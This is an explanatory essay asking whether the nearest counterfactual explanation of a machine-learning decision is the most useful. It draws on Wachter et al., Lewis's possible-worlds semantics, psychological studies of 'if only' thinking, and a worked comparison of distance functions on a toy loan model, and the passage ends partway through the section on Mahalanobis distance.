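# Searching for the nearest counterfactual, and whether nearer counterfactuals are more useful

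## What a counterfactual explanation is and why methods look for the nearest one

A counterfactual explanation tells a person how an input to an automated system would have had to differ for the system to give another output. A typical example is "You would have got the loan if your income had been £8,000 higher." Explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to people, has produced many ways of generating these explanations. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) surveyed 100 distinct methods in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*. Most methods search for the altered input closest to the original, on the assumption that a closer one is more useful to the person who receives it.

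In this literature, a model is a function that takes a description of a case and returns an output. The description gives a value for each feature, such as income or age. An algorithm usually fits the function to past cases. A classifier is a model whose output is one of a fixed set of classes, such as "approve" and "refuse".

Take a lender that approves a loan whenever

income − 2 × debt + 3 × years in job ≥ 20,

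with income and debt in thousands of pounds. An applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 12 and 2 years in the job. The score is 30 − 24 + 6 = 12, so the lender refuses. Real models are seldom this legible, which is why people want explanations of them.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a classifier switches from one output to another. Here it is a plane in three-dimensional space, made up of every combination of income, debt and years that scores exactly 20. The applicant is 8 points short of it. Raising income by 8 would make up the difference, as would lowering debt by 4, spending two years and eight months more in the job, or any number of combinations of smaller changes. An income of 450 would also be enough. Each of these altered applicants is a counterfactual, so a method needs a rule for choosing among them.

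### Where the definition comes from

The standard definition comes from a paper about European data-protection law, *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). The paper sought a form of explanation that a company could give without disclosing the inside of its model. Its template gives the values of certain variables and the score the model returned, then states what score the model would have returned if those variables had had other specified values "and all other variables had remained constant". For example, the lender would tell the applicant that it refused because their debt was 12, and that it would have approved if their debt had been 8, with the same income and time in the job.

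They wanted such explanations to help a person understand why the system reached its decision, give the person grounds to contest it, and show what the person could change to get a different result from the current model in future. These aims require different information. An applicant who suspects that the lender has recorded the wrong debt needs to know that debt affected the decision, while one who plans to reapply next year needs to know what to do about the debt.

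Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wrote that an ideal counterfactual explanation "would alter values as little as possible" and so describe a closest possible world, an idea they took from philosophers such as David Lewis. Their search therefore balances staying close to the original input against reaching the desired output.

They qualified that ideal heavily. They declined to say which measure of distance between worlds is right, and offered the one they used as a "sensible first choice" for others to refine. They also thought that in many situations several diverse counterfactuals would be more informative than the single closest one. A single counterfactual may rest on a correct fact that the person cannot change and omit one that the person could have changed.

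The wording also changed from "closest possible world" in the abstract of the 2017 preprint to "close possible world" in the abstract of the 2018 journal version, *Counterfactual explanations without opening the black box*. The 2018 abstract allows that several explanations may correspond to different choices of nearby worlds. It still refers to "the smallest change to the world", and the body of the article keeps the closest world as the ideal.

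Later definitions mostly kept the nearest counterfactual as the ideal but dropped the earlier qualifications. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, write the task as an optimisation problem. Given an input *x*, a model *f* and a desired output *y′*, the aim is to find the *x′* that minimises *d*(*x*, *x′*) subject to *f*(*x′*) = *y′*, where the distance function *d* turns the differences between two inputs into one number. The solution is the nearest counterfactual. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, report that the definition in use is still the "closest" input with a different outcome, though methods differ in how they define closeness. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) applies the idea to text, where a counterfactual is more minimal if it preserves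 more of the original wording.

Several counterfactuals can also tie for nearest. If distance is the number of changed features, then a higher income, a lower debt and a longer time in the job are each at distance one. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, observe that a strict closest-world reading has to cover every tied point, joined by "or", and that listing them all can take a lot of computation or be infeasible.

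### Validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility

Four properties come up constantly in this literature, and writers often run them together. Some altered versions of the applicant help to separate them.

| Altered applicant | Score | Lender's decision | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 35 | 17 | Refuse | 1 |
| Income 38 | 20 | Approve | 1 |
| Income 45 | 27 | Approve | 1 |
| Debt 8 | 20 | Approve | 1 |
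| Income 34, debt 10 | 20 | Approve | 2 |

A counterfactual is valid if the proposed change gives the output it is said to give. An income of 35 is closer to the original than 38 is, but it isn't valid because the lender would still refuse. Closeness and validity generally conflict because a point close to the original tends to get a similar prediction, as noted in *counterfactuals* (2023), which describes an R software package.

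Proximity is how close a counterfactual is to the original input under a chosen distance function. An income of 38 is closer than one of 45 on any sensible measure, but comparing it with a debt of 8 requires deciding how many pounds of income count as much as a pound of debt. Published proximity scores run in opposite directions, which can mislead anyone comparing results. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, put a minus sign in front of the distance, so a higher score means a nearer counterfactual. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), a lower score means a nearer one.

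Sparsity is how few features a counterfactual changes, whatever the size of each change. Changing income to 38 is as sparse as changing it to 45. The mixed change in the last row is less sparse because it changes two features, though neither change is large. *NICE* (2021) treats sparsity as a special case of proximity, since the number of changed features is a distance. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation metrics, uses sparsity and proximity to assess minimality, which is whether a counterfactual changes the input no more than it needs to. Changing income to 45 is not minimal because 38 would have been enough.

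A counterfactual is computationally plausible if it fits the data the model was trained on, and psychologically plausible if a person finds it believable or easy to imagine. Advice to wait until the age of 140, an example in *NICE*, fails the computational test. A near counterfactual can lack either kind of plausibility. Verma and colleagues illustrate a case in which the shortest path across the decision boundary leaves the region containing the training data, while a somewhat longer path stays inside it. Keane and colleagues give the example of a house with 2.312 rooms, which is very close to a house with two rooms but makes no sense to a buyer. Wachter and colleagues had already seen the problem in image classifiers, where a change too small to see can switch the output. They concluded that it is at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a possible world as to be close.

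### The nearness hypothesis

Mothilal and colleagues assume that the counterfactuals closest to the original input "can be the most useful to a user". They introduce this claim with the word "Intuitively" and offer little else to support it.

A testable version of the nearness hypothesis has to fix the input, the model, the desired output and the distance function. The hypothesis is then that, of two valid counterfactuals, the one at the smaller distance is more useful to the person who receives it. An experiment in which people do better with a near counterfactual than with no explanation does not test this. A proper test compares nearer counterfactuals with farther ones, preferably with the same number of changed features, since otherwise sparsity might explain the result. Such tests were scarce when Keane and colleagues surveyed 100 methods. Researchers had tested only 21% of the methods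 on users, and only 7 in a user study that compared one method with another.

A claim that nearer counterfactuals are more useful also needs to specify what they are useful for, because the arguments for nearness and the findings that would count against it both depend on what the person wants to do.

The usual argument that nearer counterfactuals help people understand a decision is that a small change leaves little to read. Wachter and colleagues chose a distance function that tends to leave most features unchanged, because they thought the results would be easier to communicate and comprehend. Verma and colleagues likewise appeal to the view that people find shorter explanations easier. But these are arguments for sparsity, which means changing few features, rather than for changing them by small amounts. "If your income had been 45" is exactly as long as "if your income had been 38",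 so a defender of nearness needs another argument, perhaps that 38 shows how narrowly the applicant missed. The hypothesis that nearness helps understanding would be doubtful if readers of nearer counterfactuals were no better at saying what the decision depended on than readers of equally sparse, farther ones. How well people feel they have understood is weaker evidence, because a reader can be confident and wrong.

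A counterfactual might also be used to predict the model's outputs on other inputs. How well an observer can do this after seeing an explanation is called simulatability. It is not among the three aims that Wachter and colleagues set out in 2017, and they warned that counterfactuals may not suffice where people need to understand how a system functions. Mothilal and colleagues, however, assume in one of their evaluations that people will extrapolate from counterfactuals to guess the local decision boundary. The argument for nearness is that a near counterfactual gives information about the model's behavior close to the original input. Suppose more income never hurts. An applicant who hears that 38 would have been enough knows that the threshold is above 30 and no higher than 38. One who hears 45 has a range nearly twice as wide. An applicant who also knows that 38 is the smallest sufficient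 income knows the threshold exactly, but still doesn't know how much weight debt has, or whether the same threshold applies to applicants with other debts. If people predicted outputs on new inputs no better after seeing nearer counterfactuals than after seeing farther ones, that would count against the hypothesis. Experimenters would have to test inputs both near the original and far from it, since the argument only implies local knowledge.

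Before accepting or contesting a decision, a person needs to know which recorded facts to check. Wachter and colleagues point out that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law, lets people correct inaccurate data but does not require a company to say which data mattered. Someone with a long file may therefore have to check all of it. A counterfactual that changes only a few facts gives them less to check.

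They also suggest a statistical reason. If errors enter each feature independently and follow a Laplace distribution, the probability density of an error *e* is proportional to exp(−|*e*|/*b*), where *b* is a typical size of error for that feature. The density of a set of errors is the product of these terms, so it is highest when the sum of the |*e*|/*b* is smallest. That sum has the same form as their distance function, which divides each absolute difference by the feature's spread in the data and adds the results. Under this model, the nearest counterfactual is also the most likely set of recording mistakes that would have changed the outcome. However, the spread of incomes among applicants may not resemble the spread of errors in recording them.

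The law has since moved towards this use. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union found "a genuine right to an explanation" in it, mainly so that people can contest automated decisions. A mobile operator had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The judges thought it could be enough to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result, but they did not ask for the smallest such variation.

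If people who see nearer counterfactuals catch no more false data or improper grounds for decisions, that would count against nearness here. Higher acceptance of decisions would prove little by itself, since an explanation that leads people to accept mistaken decisions doesn't help them. The nearest counterfactual can also omit an improper ground. Wachter and colleagues caution that if it does not mention race, that is no evidence that race was irrelevant.

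The case for the nearest counterfactual looks most like common sense when someone wants to act on a decision. Recourse is advice on what to change to reverse an unfavourable automated decision, and a smaller change should take less effort. *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) gives this as the reason for asking for the closest example. Verma and colleagues imagine a mortgage applicant, Alice, who could get approval with $10,000 more income or with $50,000 more, and call the smallest possible change the "most pragmatic" for her. This is hard to dispute when the changes being compared are in a single feature. Across features, distance reflects effort only under conditions that Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) call easily overlooked in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. The change in a feature has to correspond to a real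 action, the training data alone have to put different features on a common scale, and the model has to stay stable over time. The argument from effort would fail if people found more distant changes no harder to make, or won approval as often by making them.

Under the loan rule, the nearest counterfactual can fail even when it changes only one feature. Wachter and colleagues note that a rise in income may come from a change of career, which alters other variables too. Suppose the applicant is told that an income of 38 would have been enough, finds a new job at that salary and reapplies in the first week. Years in the job are now zero, so the score is 38 − 24 + 0 = 14, and the lender refuses again. With a new job at 45, the farther counterfactual, the applicant would have scored 21 and got the loan.

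## Arguments from philosophy and psychology

Wachter and colleagues borrowed the "closest possible world" from a theory of what makes counterfactual statements true. Robert Stalnaker published one version in 1968, and David Lewis published another in his 1973 book *Counterfactuals*. A possible world is a complete way that things could have been. For Stalnaker, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true when C holds in the A-world (a world where A is true) that is most similar to ours. Lewis did not assume that there is always a single most similar A-world. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), his condition was that some world where A and C are both true is more similar to ours, overall, than any world where A is true and C is false.

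Similarity determines which possible worlds count when we evaluate a counterfactual. For the refused loan applicant, "if the debt had been 8, the lender would have approved" is true, even though the lender refuses in some possible worlds where the debt is 8, perhaps because the applicant also earns only 20. Those worlds don't count because the lower income is an unnecessary difference from ours. But "if the debt had been 8 and the income 20, the lender would have refused" is also true. This pair was a puzzle because, in older logics, adding a condition to the "if" part could never make a true conditional false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers developed similarity analyses mainly to study the logic of counterfactuals, and were not at first concerned with the truth-conditions of particular ones.

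### Nixon and the button

Kit Fine challenged Lewis's account in a 1975 review of his book. He considered the statement that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. Suppose that this is true, and that in fact no holocaust ever happens. A world where Nixon presses the button and a small fault stops the missiles looks far more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis's account judges the statement by the most similar worlds where Nixon presses the button, so the statement seems to come out false.

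Lewis agreed that a nuclear war makes a world far less similar to one without it in the everyday sense, but denied that counterfactuals depend on everyday similarity. He imagined a starting world with deterministic laws, where Nixon never presses the button, the launch system works perfectly and nobody could stop an attack. He then compared four kinds of world where Nixon does press it. A "miracle" here is an event that breaks the laws of the starting world.

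| World | Up to the button press | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exactly like the starting world until a tiny miracle, such as a few extra neurons firing in Nixon's brain | Nuclear war, with no more miracles |
| 2 | No miracle, so the whole past has to be different | The same laws continue to hold |
| 3 | As in world 1 | A second tiny miracle stops the signal; there is no war, but traces of the press remain |
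| 4 | As in world 1 | A vast, scattered miracle stops the signal and removes every trace, so history rejoins that of the starting world exactly |

World 3 is the one Fine had in mind. It resembles the starting world only roughly: Nixon's fingerprints are on the button, his gin bottle is emptier and a tape has recorded the click. For Fine's statement to be true, world 1 has to count as the closest of the four, and Lewis worked out which priorities would make it so:

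1. Avoid big, widespread violations of law.
2. Make the region of exact match in particular facts as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity in particular facts, even facts that matter greatly to us.

World 2 is not the nearest because a long stretch of exactly matching history outweighs one small miracle. World 4 is not the nearest either, because a huge miracle outweighs even a perfectly matching future. World 3 needs a second small miracle, which achieves only approximate similarity.

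That is awkward for anyone who cites Lewis in support of a distance function. A function that adds up the differences between two lists of facts would put world 3 very near the starting world and world 1 very far away, because it measures the approximate similarity that Lewis ranked last. The exact match that he ranked second more closely resembles sparsity, but only loosely, since he meant a match across regions of space and time rather than columns in a loan file.

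Lewis began with counterfactuals that people already accept and looked for a similarity relation that would make them true. Someone searching for the nearest counterfactual works in the opposite order, fixing a distance function first and then accepting whatever the search returns. Lewis warned against starting from offhand judgments of similarity, and thought that some similarities might count for nothing, such as the ratio of vowels to consonants in two philosophers' writings.

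Philosophers still dispute whether the reply works. Lewis's analysis was meant to make later events depend on earlier ones and not the reverse. Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, argues that it fails to do this in many ordinary cases. Hájek, in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, reports unusually wide agreement with the Stalnaker–Lewis approach, but argues that its appeals to "the most" and to "similar" both have structural problems.

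Kroedel and Huber object in *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow* that combining many aspects of similarity into one overall ranking runs into Arrow's impossibility theorem. The theorem, a result about voting, shows that no rule for merging several rankings into one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. A distance function can avoid this problem by adding up numbers instead of merging rankings, but the numbers need a common scale, which Lewis's theory doesn't supply.

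### From a true counterfactual to a useful one

Even if Lewis's theory is entirely correct, it explains when a counterfactual is true, not when it is useful. Under the lender's rule, "If your income had been 38, you would have got the loan" is true, and so are the same statements with 45 and with 450. The theory ranks the worlds where the income is 45 against one another, to rule out those with unnecessary differences, but it gives no reason to prefer the statement about 38 to the statement about 45.

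A search for the nearest counterfactual fixes the outcome, "approve", and looks for inputs that would have gone with it. The closest thing in Lewis's paper is what he called a back-tracking counterfactual, which reasons from a later event to an earlier one, as in "if the lender had approved, the debt would have had to be 8." In his example, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel. One can therefore argue that if Jim asked Jack for help today, there would have to have been no quarrel. Lewis granted that this reading is natural in some conversations. On the standard reading, though, the past stays as it was, and Jim would somehow have overcome his pride. Likewise, if the lender had approved, the applicant's debt would still have been 12 and something would have gone differently at the lender's end. This doesn't help the applicant, who wants the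 back-tracking answer. But Lewis set that reading aside, and his four priorities apply to the standard one.

Wachter and colleagues remarked that their alterations to variables were more similar to Pearl's "mini-surgeries" than to Lewis's "miracles". Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, represents a causal system as a set of equations, each giving the value of one variable in terms of its causes. To ask what would have happened if income had been 45, one deletes the equation that determines income, sets income to 45 and solves the remaining equations. This involves no search for a nearest world, because whoever asks the question picks the value, and 45 is as legitimate as 38. Wachter and colleagues also departed from Pearl, since their template holds all the other inputs constant, whereas Pearl's procedure lets a change in one variable affect others, as when a new job resets the applicant's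 years in the job.

Wachter and colleagues drew more immediately on the theory of knowledge. On one proposal, a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false, which we check by looking at the nearest possible worlds where it is false. Wachter and colleagues adapted this by treating a model's output like a belief, so that a fact explains the output if the output would have been different without that fact. Here too, choosing the nearest world keeps everything else the same while one thing varies.

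This gives some support to explanations that leave out needless changes. A lender could truthfully tell the applicant that it would have approved someone with an income of 45, a debt of 5 and nine years in the job. The applicant would not know which of the three had mattered, which would make the decision harder to understand and contest. But this is again an argument for sparsity, not for making the change in one feature as small as possible. Defending the smallest possible change requires evidence from psychology that people find small departures from reality easier to think about or more convincing.

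### Near misses and "if only"

Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *The Simulation Heuristic*, asked students about two travellers who share a limousine to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive 30 minutes after both their flights were due to leave. Mr. Crane's flight left on time, but Mr. Tees's was delayed and left only five minutes before he got there. Of the students who answered, 96% said that Mr. Tees would be more upset, even though both men had expected to miss their flights and both did. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that Mr. Tees can more easily imagine having arrived in time, and that people judge how possible something was by how easily they can imagine it.

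In this study, nearness affected how bad people expected someone to feel. An applicant who misses the cutoff for a loan by one point may well be more upset than one who misses it by thirty, without understanding the decision any better.

A second study examined which alternatives people think of. About 120 students read about Mr. Jones, who died when a drugged teenager drove a truck into his car at an intersection. They completed the sentence "If only..." as his family and friends might have. In one version, Mr. Jones had left work at the regular time but taken an unusual route home. In the other, he had left unusually early and driven his regular route. When the route was unusual, 33 students changed the route in their first answer and 2 changed the time. When the time was unusual, 16 changed the time and 8 changed the route.

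None of the students wrote that Mr. Jones would have been safe if he had reached the intersection two or three seconds earlier. On almost any numerical measure, that is the smallest change to the story that would have saved him, so a search for the nearest counterfactual should find it. Kahneman and Tversky called the omission typical, saying that people do not undo events by making arbitrary changes to continuous variables. The omission does not show that such changes are useless to people, however. The students were writing down a grieving family's thoughts, whereas an applicant who plans to reapply has a good reason to want the exact figure.

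The same study raises two more problems for distance functions. First, students preferred to replace something unusual with something normal, which Kahneman and Tversky compared to skiing downhill. They proposed that the psychological distance from an exception to the norm is shorter than the distance back, whereas the usual distance functions give the same number both ways. Second, the preferred alternative depends on who is thinking about it. In another version of the story, the teenager, now called Tom, had grabbed the keys from a table after a quarrel with his father. Of the students who answered for Tom's relatives, 68% removed him from the scene, mostly by keeping the keys off the table. Only 28% of those who answered for Mr. Jones's relatives mentioned Tom.

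Kahneman and Tversky also suggested, from informal observation, that the plausibility of an imagined chain of events depends more on its weakest link than on the number of links. If that holds for explanations, two easy changes could seem more believable than one hard change, and ranking explanations by the number of features they change would put them in the wrong order.

Kahneman and Miller (1986), in *Norm Theory*, built a general account on these findings. They proposed that each event brings its own alternatives to mind after the fact, and that it seems abnormal if they come easily. They explained Lewis's intuition that some alternatives are closer to reality than others by mutability, which is how readily people imagine a feature being otherwise. A possibility should seem close if changing some mutable features would lead to it. This reverses the order a defender of the nearness hypothesis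 assumes, because closeness becomes the result of being easy to imagine rather than the cause. The emotional side of the theory has held up. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018) describes two preregistered studies with 684 participants, which again linked stronger regret to bad outcomes that follow exceptional behaviour.

Ruth Byrne and other psychologists have also found that people tend to change events that are recent, exceptional or under someone's control, as Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) summarise in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*. None of these three tendencies is about the size of a change. If the applicant owes 12 because of a car they bought last month, and has earned 30 for years, they will probably think "if only I hadn't bought the car" before they think of a raise. A method given only the numbers 12 and 30 can't take this into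 account. Byrne (2019), in *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, cautioned that not all counterfactuals are equally helpful to human comprehension. A preference for controllable events is sensible in advice about reapplying, but someone who wants to know why the lender refused may need to hear about a fact that nobody could have controlled.

### Does similar mean plausible?

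Stanley, Stewart and De Brigard (2017) tested a psychological version of Lewis's theory in *Counterfactual Plausibility and Comparative Similarity*, though Lewis did not intend the theory as psychology. They asked people to describe 34 specific events from their own past, half good and half bad. A week later the participants imagined a better or a worse way each event could have gone, such as jumping over a backpack in a lecture hall instead of tripping on it. The next day they imagined the same alternatives again and rated each from 1 to 7 on several scales, including how plausible it was, how similar it was to the real memory and how easy it was to imagine.

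In data from 44 participants, alternatives that seemed more similar also seemed more plausible, with a correlation of about 0.42 for worse alternatives and 0.41 for better ones. Ease of imagining, which Kahneman and Tversky had stressed, correlated less strongly with plausibility, at 0.15 and 0.22. The use of real memories is a strength because, as Miceli and De Brigard point out, much of what psychologists know about plausibility comes from invented scenarios. But a correlation of 0.42 accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in plausibility. The same person also gave both ratings in the same sitting, so an alternative may have seemed similar because it seemed plausible. And Stanley and colleagues pooled roughly 650 ratings in each correlation, so part of the link could come from participants who gave high ratings to everything.

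*Perceived similarity of imagined possible worlds affects judgments of counterfactual plausibility* (De Brigard, Henne and Stanley, 2021) reports seven studies, with 6,405 participants in all, in which perceived similarity again predicted plausibility. With that many participants, chance is an unlikely explanation. When people attended to the differences between an imagined world and the real one, the imagined world seemed less similar to them and the counterfactual less plausible. This is some evidence that the judgment of similarity comes before the judgment of plausibility. It also means that the same alternative can seem nearer or farther depending on what a person attends to, whereas a distance function assigns it a single number.

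Keane and colleagues objected to treating proximity as plausibility. They wrote that there was no concrete evidence, such as a study of human ratings, that plausible counterfactuals are more similar to the facts, and that plausibility depends heavily on what a person knows about the domain. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022), which Keane co-wrote, likewise notes that psychologists have not commonly equated plausibility with similarity, and more often describe it as coherence with prior knowledge.

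The claim about evidence was too strong, because Stanley and colleagues had published such ratings four years earlier. Kuhl and colleagues cite such research for the view that similarity is one part of plausibility, alongside likelihood and fit with what a person already knows. They use it to suggest why players of their Alien Zoo learning game did better with the nearest counterfactuals than with computationally plausible ones. By contrast, people in Delaney and colleagues' image-editing studies made larger changes than they needed to.

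Prior knowledge and similarity may be compatible, because what people know about causes affects which alternatives seem close. In the experiment in *Causal inference shapes counterfactual plausibility* (2023), participants learned about the diet of a fictional animal and judged, for example, how much it could plausibly have eaten today instead of one berry. When the amount eaten was a clue to an underlying cause, participants inferred the cause and used it to judge the alternatives. This fits a theory on which a possibility is plausible if a local change to the causes of what happened could have produced it. That is also a kind of nearness, but it is measured in causes, so two amounts equally far from one berry could differ a good deal in plausibility.

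The rest of the objection from Keane and colleagues is harder to answer. They knew of no user study that had confirmed any distance function as a good stand-in for psychological distance, and the similarity in the memory studies was rated by people, not computed from a list of features. A counterfactual can also be useful without being plausible. A woman whose lender tells her that it would have approved her loan if she had lived two streets away may find that very hard to believe. But if she wants to contest the decision, it may be the most useful thing she could learn.

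## How closeness is measured

A program that searches for the nearest counterfactual relies on a distance function instead of human judgments of similarity. Researchers use many distance functions, and Domnich (2025) writes in *Advancing Human-Centric Counterfactual Explanations in Explainable AI* that the choice among them in evaluations "often appears arbitrary".

The choice of distance function can determine which counterfactual a person receives. The refused loan applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 12 and 2 years in the job. The table lists four altered versions of this applicant that the lender would approve, with their distances from the original under five common functions. Bold marks the nearest version under each function.

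| Candidate (income, debt, years) | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ | L1 divided by MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (38, 12, 2) | **1** | 8 | 8 | 8 | **0.8** |
| C (30, 8, 2) | **1** | **4** | 4 | 4 | 2.0 |
| D (32, 10.5, 3) | 3 | 4.5 | **2.69** | **2** | 1.45 |
| E (45, 9, 5) | 3 | 21 | 15.6 | 15 | 4.5 |

B, C and D each come first, or tie for first, in two of the columns, so calling any of them "the nearest counterfactual" means nothing until someone has chosen a distance function. E can't come first on its own in any of these columns, under any weighting of the features, because each of its changes is larger than the matching change in D. The choice of function determines the order of two candidates only when each has a smaller change than the other in some feature, as B and C do with income and debt.

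### Counting changes and adding them up

In the formulas below, *x* is the original input, *x′* is the counterfactual, and the subscript *i* picks out one feature.

L0(*x*, *x′*) = the number of features *i* for which *x′ᵢ* ≠ *xᵢ*

L0 measures sparsity by counting the features that change. For categorical features, such as occupation, it is usually called Hamming distance, which is also used in tests of language models. L0 ignores the size of each change, so a search that minimises L0 alone does not favour an income of 38 over one of 450.

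L1(*x*, *x′*) = Σᵢ |*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*|

L1, or Manhattan distance, adds up the sizes of the changes. It also tends to give sparse counterfactuals, as the loan rule shows. The applicant is 8 points short. An extra unit of income is worth 1 point, a unit less debt is worth 2, and an extra year in the job is worth 3. Under L1 every unit of change adds the same distance, so the shortest way to gain 8 points is to change only the feature that gives the most points per unit. If the search can use any input, and not just the four candidates, the nearest counterfactual is two years and eight months more in the job, with nothing else changed. The nearest counterfactual may change more than one feature when a feature reaches a limit or the decision boundary curves.

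L2(*x*, *x′*) = √( Σᵢ (*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*)² )

L2, or Euclidean distance, is the length of a straight line between the two points. It squares each change before adding them, so one large change can count for more than several small ones. The changes in D are 2, 1.5 and 1, whose squares add up to 7.25, giving a distance of 2.69. C has a single change of 4, so its distance is 4. Among all possible inputs, the nearest under L2 raises income by 0.57, lowers debt by 1.14 and adds 1.71 years, in proportion to the points each feature contributes per unit. L2 suits features that are coordinates in physical space, but in a loan file it tends to produce several small, odd instructions where one would have been enough.

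L∞(*x*, *x′*) = maxᵢ |*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*|

Under L∞, only the largest single change counts. The nearest possible input changes income, debt and years by 1.33 each. L∞ is a reasonable measure for images, where a cap on the change to any one pixel can keep the whole alteration invisible. It makes less sense for a loan file with a hundred features, since a counterfactual that changed all of them by 2 would be as near as one that changed only income by 2. Wachter and colleagues made a related complaint that most research on fooling image classifiers favoured small changes to many variables over sparse changes that a person could interpret.

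### Putting features on one scale

Raw distances also depend on the units. The table measures money in thousands of pounds. In pounds, the L1 distance to C is 4,000 and to D is 2,000 + 1,500 + 1 = 3,501, so D replaces C as the nearest.

Wachter and colleagues found that unscaled distance can produce unrealistic counterfactuals on real data. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and score on the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. They then searched for the nearest counterfactual that would give each student an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3. With unscaled squared L2 distance, the nearest counterfactual had a grade average of 8.4 and an LSAT score of 20.6, though American grade averages usually run from 0 to 4. For another student, the search proposed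 a grade average of −1.6. Grade averages vary over a much narrower range than test scores, so without scaling, a change of several grade points counted as small.

The remedy is to divide each difference by some measure of how much the feature varies. The simplest is its range, the gap between the highest and lowest values:

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σᵢ |*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*| / rangeᵢ

Dividing each difference by the feature's range removes the units, and anyone who knows the permitted range of each feature can do it without individual records. However, one extreme value can change every distance. Suppose five applicants have incomes of 20, 25, 30, 40 and 60, a range of 40, while their debts have a range of 40 and their times in the job a range of 20. Counterfactual C is then nearest at 0.10, followed by D at 0.14 and B at 0.20. If the income of 60 were 500 instead, the income range would be 480 and the distance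 to B would fall to 0.02, making B the nearest and changing the advice.

Wachter and colleagues avoided this by using the median absolute deviation, or MAD. To find it, take the median of a feature, work out how far each value lies from that median, and take the median of those gaps. For the five incomes, the median is 30 and the gaps are 10, 5, 0, 10 and 30, so the MAD is 10. With 500 in place of 60, the last gap becomes 470 and the MAD is still 10. Their distance function is

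*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σᵢ |*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*| / MADᵢ

The last column of the first table uses MADs of 10 for income, 2 for debt and 2 for years. For the student with the impossible grade average, the MAD-scaled distance changed only the LSAT score, raising it to 34.9. Scaling the squared L2 distance by standard deviations gave a similar result but changed both features, giving a grade average of 2.9 and an LSAT score of 34.1.

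Dividing by the MAD requires a representative sample of the data, and it fails for some features. If more than half of applicants have no savings, the MAD of savings is zero and the formula divides by zero. The MAD is also zero for almost any yes-or-no feature.

A less obvious difficulty is that the MAD measures how much a feature varies across applicants, not how easily one applicant can change it. Candidate B comes first because incomes vary widely, but that does not mean any one applicant could easily get a raise of 8. Ages also vary widely, and no applicant can get younger. Wachter and colleagues presented the scaling as a way to let volatile features vary more freely. That is sensible if the aim is to find a counterfactual that looks unremarkable beside the rest of the data, but it is a weak argument for the scaling if the distance is meant to represent effort.

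### Categories and mixed data

Most files about people mix numbers with categories. There is no halfway point between renting and owning a home, or between a teacher and an engineer, so a function has to price a change of category in some other way. Gower's distance gives every feature a score between 0 and 1 and takes the average:

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = (1/*m*) Σᵢ *sᵢ*

Here *m* is the number of features. For a numeric feature, *sᵢ* is the difference divided by the range. For a categorical feature, *sᵢ* is 0 if the value stays the same and 1 if it changes. This is easy to compute, but it weights changes of category heavily. Going from renting to owning adds as much distance as going from the lowest income in the data to the highest.

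The other common measure adds L0 for the categories to MAD-scaled L1 for the numbers, and it can err in the opposite direction. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (Asael, Deutch and colleagues, 2026) compares two New York property listings, a Manhattan condo with one bedroom, one bathroom and 679 square feet, and a house with five bedrooms, six bathrooms and 4,357 square feet. Using MADs of 1, 1 and 608.5, the numerical differences come to 4 + 5 + 6.04 = 15.04. The differences in property type and neighbourhood add only 2. Changing the neighbourhood therefore adds as much distance as adding one bathroom, even though the neighbourhood may matter more to the price than anything else in the listing.

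Both recipes also treat all changes within a categorical feature alike. Asael and colleagues tried a custom distance function for census records, in which a move from farming or fishing to a professional occupation had a distance of 4 and a change from widowed to never married had an infinite distance. They used each distance function to repair unrealistic counterfactuals by finding the nearest record that satisfied a set of logical rules about the data.

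| Function minimised | Features changed | L0 plus L1/MAD | Custom distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 2.55 | 8.82 | 191.03 |
| L0 plus L1/MAD | 2.55 | 5.21 | 96.54 |
| Custom distance | 2.55 | 5.21 | 5.68 |

The last two rows are identical except in the final column. Under the combined function, many repairs tied for nearest, so the program could return an absurd one. The custom function broke these ties, and the program then found far more sensible repairs that were just as close by the combined function. To use the custom function, someone must first write down the distance between every pair of occupations, which takes judgment and, for a long list, a lot of work.

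### Features that vary together

Every function so far treats features as if they were independent. In real data, people with high incomes may also have large debts, so that a high income with no debt is more unusual than either value suggests. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = √( (*x′* − *x*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x′* − *x*) )

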